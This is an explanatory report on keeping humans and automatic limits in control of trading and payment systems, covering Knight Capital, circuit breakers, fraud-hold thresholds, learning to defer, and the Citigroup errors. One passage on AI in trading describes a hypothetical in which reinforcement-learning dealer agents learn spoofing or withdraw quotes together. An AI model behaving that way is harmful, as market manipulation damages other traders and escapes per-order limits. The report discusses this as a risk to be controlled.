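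When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer counted the shares already traded. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not show each account's limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

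Over the next 45 minutes, technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well, which made the problem worse.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

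Knight did have some controls. A price collar limited orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not cover these orders, which had arrived before the opening. Even if it had, it would not have stopped Power Peg from repeating orders at normal prices. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm was already familiar with automatic shutdowns, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut themselves down when they lost too much.

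### How a position limit caps the loss

The loss from a fault that continues until someone stops it is roughly:

*loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)*

Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff noticed the growing position at the opening, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do and carrying it out. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. With such guidance, they could have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards.

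An automatic position limit works differently, because it stops new orders once the firm's position reaches a set size:

*loss ≤ position limit × fall in the value of the position, as a share of its size*

This formula does not include people's reaction time. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion in positions and lost about 6.9% of that. At the same percentage, a $100 million limit would have kept the loss to about $6.9 million, and the $2 million limit Knight had already chosen for the account would have kept it to about $140,000.

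The table compares these cases, assuming for simplicity that the positions and the losses built up evenly:

| What stops the orders | Time until they stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, as happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| Staff, after ten minutes | 10 minutes | $102 million |
| Staff who get an alert after 5 seconds, decide in 10 and need 1 to act | 16 seconds | $2.7 million |
| An automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $6.9 million |
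| An automatic limit of $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |

Very quick staff would have done better than the looser of the two limits. But few people could understand such a fault and decide to shut down a major system in ten seconds, and the firm would have to rely on them to do so every time. The tighter limit would have taken effect before most people could react.

The real figures would have differed somewhat, because the failed repair made Knight's losses build up unevenly and a position can keep losing value until the firm sells it. The limit also has to include orders on their way to the market. Knight's position limits left these out, so the firm could have exceeded the limits even if they had been automatic. A limit as tight as $2 million might also have stopped sound orders at times, because the account held positions from several sources.

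### Halting the market

A firm's own limits can't help when trouble comes from many firms at once. Exchanges can then halt trading for everyone, which gives traders time to check their systems and place new orders.

The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, described in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by SEC staff and the US futures regulator. When traders were already nervous, a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and caused the algorithm to sell faster.

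At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers came in. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, some to a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

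Five seconds is too short for people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving buy orders time to build up again. This is only one case, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

Regulators have since introduced longer halts. The SEC staff's answers mention one mechanism, limit up-limit down, which covers individual US shares. For most large companies, it keeps trades within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, with wider bands near the close. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. These halts are long enough for a person to telephone a client or switch off an algorithm. Market-wide halts took effect four times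 in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time without a crash like the one in 2010.

Halts can also make a sell-off worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, uses a theoretical model to show how prices can become more volatile as a halt gets closer. China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall, which left little room between the two. Both halts took effect on the first trading day under the rules and again on the fourth, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the rules.

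Halting one security can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and exchange-traded funds 1,278 times. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price in line with the basket by buying one and selling the other. That is hard to do when the fund or some of the shares in its basket are not trading. Halts therefore seem to work better when the thresholds are far apart and closely linked securities stop and restart together.

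### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim want to end the race for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions. In their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It would then carry out all the trades at the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Unfilled orders could go into the next auction.

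If auctions are held every tenth of a second, a trader with a lead of 10 microseconds gains an advantage only when news arrives just before an auction closes, which happens for about one piece of news in 10,000. The rest of the time, the fast traders all reach the same auction and have to compete on price. Suppose someone is offering a share at £10.00 when news raises its value to £10.05. At present, the first trader to react buys it at £10.00 and keeps the 5p. In an auction, several traders would bid for it and push the price towards £10.05, so most of the 5p would go to the seller.

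The proposal has met several objections. Traders would have to wait for each auction without seeing current orders, and could find it harder to offset a trade on one exchange with one on another if the auctions were not synchronised. If only one exchange switched to auctions, it might lose customers to those that kept continuous trading. Budish, Lee and Shim accept in later work that exchanges have little reason to switch, because they earn money by selling fast connections and data. In March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced its auctions, which it had held every few seconds, with continuous trading.

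Auctions at such short intervals would still leave no time for human approval, but they could improve the automatic checks. When firms compete over microseconds, each extra check slows a firm down and may lose it the trade, so firms have a reason to keep checks short. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that auctions would weaken this incentive to sacrifice sound code for speed.

### Review after trading

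After the market closes, people have time to look for problems that no one could have caught during the day. RTS 6 requires surveillance software that can replay a firm's orders and trades and raise alerts about possible manipulation by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. Staff investigate the alerts and report suspicious cases to the regulator. The FCA received 3,806 such reports in 2025, 82% of them about insider dealing, according to its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026).

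This work has the same staffing problem as live review, though its deadlines are longer. The FCA's 2025 review found that at some firms a few people were responsible for a large volume of alerts, and that firms without formal procedures often took longer to close them. Some firms did better by having someone re-examine a random sample of closed alerts.

Firms must also review their controls. Under RTS 6, a firm's risk function assesses its algorithms and controls in an annual report, which senior management must approve. In the United States, a broker's chief executive must certify each year that its controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate less than five months before the failure. It mistakenly said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, but correct wording would not have stopped the orders.

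Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for changing only that system and not asking whether its other systems could send faulty orders. A review is much more useful if it leads a firm to look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

British firms now seem to take their annual assessments more seriously. The FCA found that the assessments had improved since its 2018 review, although some still left out parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA used attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm's leadership, to make sure two of the firms made progress.

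### Where AI sits in trading systems

The most detailed recent account of AI in these systems is *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body that banks, investors and trading firms fund and belong to. The paper draws on discussions with FMSB's members, and FMSB says a Bank of America executive chaired the working group. It concludes that there is no clear need at present for separate AI rules on model risk. That conclusion would suit the members, so the paper's reassurances deserve some caution, but its description of how firms use AI is specific and useful.

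According to the FMSB, firms most often use AI in small modules that supply information to a larger trading system, such as price forecasts or estimates of how easily a share will trade. Conventional software then places the orders. Some firms also use AI for decisions within the system, such as which venue to send an order to or how to split a large one. The FMSB found no fully autonomous AI in trading.

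Language models are even further from the market. In the FMSB's example of a currency dealer, a language model reads news, central bank data and analysts' reports and turns them into a signal about market sentiment. Other models combine this signal with market data, and a separate algorithm sets prices and places orders. The FMSB says the language model is kept several steps away from clients and exchanges because of latency. Staff can also test a simple signal against what the market did next, which would be harder with pages of text.

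If latency is the main obstacle, though, the separation may not last as models get faster. ESMA reports that some firms use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms act on, "often directly with no human intervention". This is compatible with the FMSB's more cautious-sounding account, because the human supervision the FMSB describes consists of limits, monitoring and the power to intervene, and doesn't require anyone to look at a signal before the algorithm trades on it. The FCA also reports that firms are testing AI thoroughly and deploying it cautiously.

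The FMSB emphasizes keeping limits outside the AI. In the systems it describes, price collars, order-size caps and position limits are separate software that every order has to pass, whatever the model recommends. The limits therefore work even when no one can explain the model's output, a situation the FMSB expects to become more common as models grow more complex. If AI also ran the limits, a single error might both produce a bad order and let it through. The FMSB lists the use of AI in these controls among the changes that could create new risks for the whole market.

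The review's hardest case is a hypothetical one in which two large dealers each use a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from the results of its own trades, to quote prices for corporate bonds. The agents adjust their prices and order sizes with limited human input. Both might respond to the same event by withdrawing their quotes at once, leaving few buyers just when people want to sell. One agent might treat a price movement it had caused as a signal, and trade more because of it. An agent might also learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders to trade. That is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, even if nobody designed the agent to do it.

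Position limits would cap what each dealer could lose in these situations, but wouldn't prevent the harm to other traders. Every order in a spoofing pattern could be within its price and size limits, and two agents that stop quoting send no orders for a limit to block. The FMSB therefore calls for independent controls to detect patterns of behaviour, and for a named person accountable for each agent. It accepts that this much autonomy would strain the existing rules, because it would be unclear how to test such a system or judge whether its controls were adequate.

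## How can a suspicious payment reach a person in time?

A person can review a suspicious payment in time if the bank's software flags it before the money leaves and the rules allow the bank to delay it. That person may be a fraud analyst at the bank, or the customer, who sees a warning and decides whether to go ahead. Analysts have limited time, so the bank also needs a way to choose which payments are worth delaying.

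By the time a victim complains, it is usually too late to recover the money. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that handled about 5.9 billion payments a month in 2025. Nobody can reverse a completed Pix payment. The victim's bank can only ask the payee's bank to block whatever is still in the account. In 2025, these requests returned 9% of the money in accepted claims, according to Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *PixSim*, describes a gang that moved 863,000 reais through four layers of accounts in under five hours. The accounts that received money from five victims passed it on within two to four minutes.

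### How a fraud model scores a payment

When a customer sends a builder £400, the bank's software first collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, the time of day, whether the phone is new, whether the customer has paid this account before, and how much the customer usually sends. Some payment systems also supply facts about the payee. In Brazil, the paying bank looks up the payee in a central directory, which shows the account's age, how many payments it has received over the past 90 days and 12 months, and whether other banks have linked it to fraud.

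The model uses these facts to estimate the probability of fraud. It has learned from past payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent, which combinations of facts tend to go with fraud. A £400 payment is unremarkable by itself, but it is much more suspicious if the customer has never sent more than £50 and the payee opened their account last week. The model in *PixSim*, a simulation of the Brazilian system, adds up the results of 200 small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

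Fraud labels can be late or missing. Victims may take days or weeks to report a fraud, and some never do. If the bank refuses a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate.

Fraud is also so rare that standard measures of accuracy can mislead. Only about one payment in 18,000 in the simulation is fraudulent. A common measure, called AUC, is the chance that a model gives a random fraud a higher score than a random honest payment. Zeimarani and colleagues found that their model had an AUC of 0.94 when it could use the directory's payment counts and 0.99 when it couldn't, so it seemed better without them. But the payments it picked out for review or refusal contained 88% of the money at risk from fraud when it had the counts and only 43% when it didn't. A bank acts on a tiny number of the highest scores, which barely affect the AUC, so it should judge a model by how much fraud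 it finds among the payments the bank would stop.

### Release, refuse, ask or hold

Once it has a score, the bank can release the payment, refuse it, ask the customer to confirm it, or hold it for an analyst. If the only choices were to release or refuse, the bank would refuse when the expected loss from fraud was larger than the expected harm of turning away an honest customer:

*fraud probability × loss from fraud > (1 − fraud probability) × harm of refusing an honest payment*

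*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) gives an example in which refusing an honest payment does a tenth as much harm as missing a fraud. The bank should then refuse any payment with a fraud probability above about 9.1%. But a payment just above that threshold is still about ten times as likely to be honest as fraudulent. Refusing it may do less harm on average than releasing it, but asking someone could well be better than either.

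They also point out that banks rarely estimate the harm of a wrong refusal as carefully as they count fraud losses. Fraud losses appear in the accounts, but a customer who was embarrassed at a till may quietly move to another bank months later. A bank that underestimates this harm will refuse too many payments, and the refusals may fall mostly on certain groups, such as people living in one area.

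### When the payer is the human in the loop

A confirmation request makes the customer the human in the loop, because the payment won't go out without their answer. This works well when a thief has got into the account and the request reaches the real customer, who knows at once that they didn't make the payment.

It works less well when a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying, known as authorised push payment fraud. The customer then has to question a decision they have just made, perhaps while the fraudster is on the phone telling them which button to press. This type of fraud costs more than 180,000 people in the UK about £500 million a year, according to Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the Payment Systems Regulator. Fraudsters often create urgency. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job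 Scams* (2026) found that time pressure was the cue most clearly associated with victims paying, though the study did not test whether slowing people down would have stopped them.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings on UK adults using a mock banking app. Each participant considered three payments: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax payment. One was fraudulent and contained clues that a careful reader could spot. The researchers rewarded participants for making the honest payments and avoiding the fraudulent one. A total of 8,958 people completed all three tasks. Some versions of the app had prominent buttons for cancelling or postponing a payment, and some showed warnings mainly on payments that looked risky.

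| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Honest payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app, with typical warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Typical warnings, plus buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings only on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings only on risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made most of the difference, which suggests that people who have doubts about a payment need an easy way out more than further information. Warnings that stressed how much the customer could lose, or what other people do, cut fraudulent payments by only 18%. This effect had faded by the third payment, whereas the buttons still worked when the fraud came third.

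Warnings may work less well on real payments than in the experiment, where participants knew that some payments might be fraudulent and had no fraudster coaching them. The researchers think this made participants too wary of honest payments, so the experiment may overestimate how many of those a warning would deter. It probably also overestimates how many frauds people would spot. A trial in a live banking app would avoid these problems, but fraud is so rare that the researchers think the trial might need many millions of payments.

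The number of honest payments lost for each fraud stopped depends on how common fraud is. One payment in three was fraudulent in the experiment, compared with one in 1,000 at the imaginary bank in the earlier staffing example. Among people who would otherwise have paid, the best version of the app stopped about 82% of fraudulent payments (18 of 22) and 12% of honest ones (7 of 57). If the same effects held for every payment at that bank, customers would abandon about 150 honest payments for each fraud stopped. If the bank used this version only for the payments its model flags, they would abandon about two.

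Warnings may also stay effective if banks show them rarely. Axiom Economics argues that untargeted warnings tire people, so they learn to click through them without thinking. Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks* reports that only 33% of UK adults in a survey by an anti-fraud company said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

National Australia Bank's head of investigations says that customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after seeing real-time alerts in the six months to March 2025. The figure comes from *Scam prevention*, a blog post by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, and it is hard to interpret. It includes every abandoned payment, so some may have been legitimate, and some customers may have paid later by another route.

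Making the payer responsible for the final check also affects who bears the loss. Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* reported that, under a voluntary British code that began in 2019, banks sometimes denied refunds because customers had ignored a warning. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. Customers must still pay attention to their bank's interventions, but the regulator says warnings should be specific to the consumer, the scam and the transaction, according to BioCatch's *Future of friction in payments*. Otherwise a bank could show every customer the same warning and hold those who ignored it responsible for their losses.

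### When is a hold worth its cost?

An analyst isn't under the fraudster's influence and can look into things the customer can't see, such as other complaints about the payee. But a hold costs the bank money and makes honest customers wait. To decide whether it is worthwhile, the bank needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the payment is fraudulent
- *L*, the loss if a fraudulent payment goes out
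- *c*, the share of frauds that the review catches
- *h*, the cost of the review
- *f*, the harm done by delaying an honest payment.

If the bank releases the payment, its expected loss is *p × L*. If it holds the payment, it pays for the review, may inconvenience an honest customer, and still loses the money when the analyst misses a fraud. Holding is therefore cheaper when:

*p × L > h + (1 − p) × f + p × (1 − c) × L*

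Subtracting the last term from both sides gives the hold rule:

*p × c × L > h + (1 − p) × f*

The left side is the loss that the review can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of the hold. Solving for *p* gives the lowest fraud probability that justifies a hold:

*p > (h + f) ÷ (c × L + f)*

Suppose a fraud would cost £2,000, a review costs £10 and delaying an honest payment does £20 of harm. If reviewers catch every fraud, the threshold is 30 ÷ 2,020, or about 1.5%. If they catch only half, it is 30 ÷ 1,020, or about 2.9%. The amount at risk matters even more:

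| Loss if the payment is fraudulent | Threshold if review catches every fraud | Threshold if review catches half |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | 25% | 43% |
| £400 | 7.1% | 13.6% |
| £2,000 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| £10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

At the imaginary bank, 7.4% of flagged payments are fraudulent. At that rate, a typical flagged payment of £2,000 is easily worth holding, even if reviewers miss half the frauds. The builder's £400 payment is worth holding only if reviewers catch at least 96% of frauds. A bank that uses the same threshold for every payment will therefore hold too many small payments and too few large ones.

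For very small payments, a human review costs more than the payment itself, however likely fraud is. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) studies a service where software makes tiny purchases, with a median payment of $0.007. If a review costs $1, that is 143 times the median payment. Running the fraud detector on the test payments would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18. Reviewing single payments becomes affordable above roughly $0.50. Below that, a person can still review an account once there is enough evidence across many payments.

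The hold rule also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If victims bear the loss, a bank that considers only its own money will set *L* close to zero and hold almost nothing. If the bank must reimburse victims, it has a direct reason to hold suspicious payments. It also has less reason to care about *f*, because the customer bears most of the harm of a delay.

The fraud probability also has an upper limit, above which the bank should refuse the payment without a review. Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest payment of £2,000 does £200 of harm, and that reviewers never refuse an honest payment. If reviewers catch half the frauds, a hold is the cheapest choice for fraud probabilities between 2.9% and about 14%. If they catch 90%, the range widens to between 1.6% and about 45%. A bank with better reviewers should therefore hold many more payments for review, including some that it would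 otherwise refuse outright.

### Sharing out a limited number of analysts

The hold rule applies to each payment separately and assumes an analyst is free. When all analysts are busy, each new hold makes another payment wait longer. The bank then has to choose the payments that would benefit most from an analyst's review, which is a problem of deferral under limited capacity.

The simplest methods use only the model's score or its uncertainty to decide which cases to pass on to a person. A newer approach, learning to defer, also estimates how likely a person is to get each case right. A case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for an analyst, so passing it on may waste the analyst's time.

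Few public records of analysts' decisions are available for testing these methods, so *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 simulated fraud analysts whose chance of error varies from case to case. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The cases come from a set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones. Nobody has to decide on an account application within seconds, so the results show more about how to share out work than about how to review a payment in time.

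Each method's score was a weighted total of its errors, with a false alarm counting about one-nineteenth as much as a missed fraud, so lower was better. The model alone scored 918. A simple deferral rule refused the 5% of applications that the model rated most likely to be fraudulent, gave the next highest-rated to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. This rule scored between 746 and 768 across 16 arrangements of staffing and workload, roughly 18% better than the model alone.

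Raising the share of cases that analysts could review from 20% to 50% improved the score only slightly, from 753 to 746 in one comparison (lower is better), probably because the model had rated the extra cases as less suspicious and few were frauds. The choice of analysts mattered more, because an analyst who mostly repeats the model's judgment can't correct many of its mistakes. With the simple rule, a team of ordinary analysts scored 731 to 742, while a team that relied heavily on the model's score got 813 to 816.

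The same study also tried to match cases to individual analysts, but this generally did worse than random assignment. The researchers suspected that their data held too few frauds to predict each analyst's mistakes. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, had more success with a method called DeCCaF, which works in three steps:

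1. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given application correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually all that a bank has.
3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once to keep the expected cost of errors low, without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

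Assigning the whole batch together keeps the best analyst from spending the day on cases a colleague could handle equally well. DeCCaF was tested with teams of nine simulated analysts, again on account applications. In one typical setting, the penalty for errors was 4.58 units per 100 cases when the model decided alone, 4.0 when the analysts and the model shared the cases at random, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Across six settings, DeCCaF lowered the penalty by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of them, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

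The researchers designed the simulated analysts to do better, on average, than refusing every flagged application. The results therefore show only that a bank with useful analysts can gain by assigning cases carefully, not that real analysts improve on a model. The researchers warn that the best analysts may get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

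Newer methods relax other assumptions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that tracks each person's accumulated workload and gives the model more cases as the person tires. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes leaving cases with analysts by default. The software may decide cases in a given score range only if recent audits of randomly chosen cases show that it decides them well enough. This guards against relying on a model that worked last year but misses this year's scams, though it gives analysts more work.

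These studies set no deadline for each case, but a payment can't wait indefinitely. In Brazil, a bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the *PixSim* simulation, a held payment goes out late and unchecked if no analyst has reached it by then.

Zeimarani and colleagues compared two rules for using an average of six analysts, who take about six minutes on a typical case. The fixed rule refused the payments with the highest scores and held those just below them, however long the queue was. The queue-aware rule refused nothing automatically and held fewer payments as the queue grew.

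| Staffing | Fixed rule: holds that expired | Fixed rule: stolen money lost | Queue-aware rule: holds that expired | Queue-aware rule: stolen money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, with shifts matched to payment volumes | 2% | 12% | 1% | 22% |
| Six analysts, spread evenly over the day | 52% | 27% | 3% | 27% |
| Three analysts | 77% | 32% | 12% | 31% |

With no checks before payment, victims lost about 78% of the money. Matching shifts to payment volumes helped a great deal without extra staff. The fixed rule did better when there were enough analysts, because it stopped the most obvious frauds without using their time. It lost this advantage when analysts were scarce, because most of its holds expired.

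The simulated losses are probably too low in absolute terms, because every bank in the simulation uses the same rule and the fraud model is very good. With a weaker model (AUC 0.82), victims still lost 57% of the money under the fixed rule. The researchers also had to assume that analysts stop 85% of frauds in which a thief has taken over an account but only 55% of those in which the victim was tricked into paying, and that they wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments they review.

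These assumptions give a rough idea of how many honest customers would have to wait. Under the fixed rule, the six analysts wrongly refused 361 honest payments in 20 days. If that was 3% of the honest payments they reviewed, they delayed about 12,000. There were about 1,900 attempted frauds over the same period, or roughly one for every six honest payments delayed. That is a small burden in a system with about 24 million payments over those 20 days, though it would be larger with a less accurate model.

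### When the model itself is unsure

A fraud score doesn't show how much data supports it. A score of 1% for a customer's monthly rent may be based on thousands of similar payments. If the payment is unlike anything in the training data, the same score is little more than a guess and is of little use to the hold rule.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose measuring this uncertainty separately, using information from inside the model, such as how far the payment lies from the centre of the model's training data. If this measure of confidence falls below a set level, the software sends the payment to a person or puts it on hold, whatever its fraud score. Automatically refusing all such payments would harm honest customers who do something unusual, and approving them all would let new kinds of fraud through.

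Relying on the visible score also creates a security risk, because fraudsters can send many slightly different payments, watch which ones the bank approves, and work out how to stay under its threshold. The inner signal is harder for them to observe. Because fraudsters change their methods within days or weeks, the bank would have to reset the confidence level about as often.

The paper does not test this signal on payments. The signal could flag many payments that are unusual but honest, such as a first deposit on a house. Low-confidence cases could also surge when a new scam spreads or customers' habits change, and if holds expire as they do in the Brazilian simulation, many of those payments would go out unchecked. The signal would also miss frauds that the model confidently mistakes for honest payments, though random audits could catch some of them.

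### Rules that give banks more time

In the UK, a bank must normally get a payment into the payee's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days after receiving the order. To do so, it must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer by the end of the next business day. As FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) explains, the delay may last no longer than the bank needs to decide whether to make the payment, and the bank must tell the customer about it. The bank can also refuse the payment, but must normally give its reasons, according to a Treasury policy note on law firm Addleshaw Goddard's website.

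The minister responsible said the extra time would help banks and police reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell", as EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports. Four days gives an analyst time to phone the customer more than once, contact the payee's bank or involve a relative. But in the survey that Finextra reports, 75% of UK adults did not think that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours was an effective way to prevent fraud. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show how many frauds such delays stop.

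The legal test may be stricter than the hold rule. The hold rule can justify delaying a £10,000 payment when the chance of fraud is only 0.3%, but a bank would struggle to call that reasonable grounds for suspicion. The bank can still make a quick check within the ordinary deadline, which may give it grounds for a longer delay.

Brazil's 30 minutes leave much less time. An analyst who needs six minutes has to open the case within the first 24, and persuading a victim who trusts the fraudster may take longer than that. Brazil also gives time to the payee's bank, which can block a suspicious incoming payment for up to 72 hours. In the simulation without any checks before payment, these blocks returned 15% of the stolen money, and the process that starts when a victim complains returned 6.5%. Since May 2026, banks have also been able to follow stolen money into further accounts and block it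 there. Zeimarani and colleagues project that this will raise the recovery rate for claims from about 10% to 24%.

A Singapore law that took effect in July 2025 lets the police order banks to restrict the transactions of victims who refuse to believe they are being deceived, initially for up to 30 days. Such an order can stop victims from sending their savings to a fraudster, but it also takes control of the money away from people who have done nothing wrong.

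For sanctions, the European Union moved the human check from individual payments to customers. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with the sanctions lists, and they rejected many honest instant payments because staff couldn't investigate the matches within the ten-second limit. They now check their own customers against the lists at least once a day, and as soon as new EU sanctions take effect. The two banks in a payment each rely on the other to have checked its own customers. Staff can spend hours on a possible match without delaying a payment, and the number of checks depends on how many customers a bank has, not on how many payments they make.

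This works because sanctions apply to a person, whose status a bank can check in advance, whereas fraud usually depends on the particular payment. A customer who has banked honestly for 20 years can still send their savings to a criminal, and no daily check of that customer would predict it.

Banks can check in advance for accounts that criminals use to receive stolen money. Since September 2025, Brazilian banks that link one of their customers to fraud have had to reject all Pix payments to and from that customer, except refunds. Software can apply a fraud decision within seconds, but staff can take longer to make it. Since September 2026, customers have been able to contest the decision and get an answer within seven days.

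## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

Human reviewers catch some errors but miss a large share. In two experiments, professional fraud analysts missed at least half of the frauds they reviewed. Reviewers have also let through mistakes that look absurd in hindsight, including an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error made on 2 May 2022 by a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading arm, who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that traders used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system and typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the dollar value. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created 349 share orders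 worth $444 billion in total.

The trader then checked one on-screen figure, which should have shown the basket's value. But a price feed was down, and the software used −1 as the price, so the figure was −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click, without scrolling down. The trader did so. One soft warning covered the size of the whole basket, but it showed no figure because of the same missing data.

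The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final confirmation screen showed the total value of the rest, about $196 billion, which was some 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. The trader clicked "OK". The trader had already seen the expected number once and, though this is a guess, may have taken this screen for a formality.

An algorithm began selling the shares in small orders. Other automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, and a broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close.

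Two teams should have noticed the mistake, but the trader found it after seeing that a risk system showed the wrong position. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were phoning other trading desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The second team's monitoring system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

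Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000.

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have rejected every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The firm did not extend it to the European desk until 11 days after the incident.

### Three approvals for one payment to Revlon's lenders

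Two years earlier, a different part of Citigroup had made a large payment by mistake even though three people had worked on it. Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it was supposed to send them interest. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, explains that the easiest and perhaps only way to do this in the bank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

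One employee entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager approved it. To keep the principal inside the bank, they needed to change three settings. All three people believed that changing one was enough, contrary to the bank's instructions. They then saw a final warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount. They would have expected the same warning on a correct payment, because the interest was meant to leave the bank.

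Citibank sent the lenders the full principal out of its own money and discovered the mistake the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so they had good reason to want to keep the money. A trial judge let them keep it, but the appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with all ten lenders in the dispute that December, according to Law360's running case record, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

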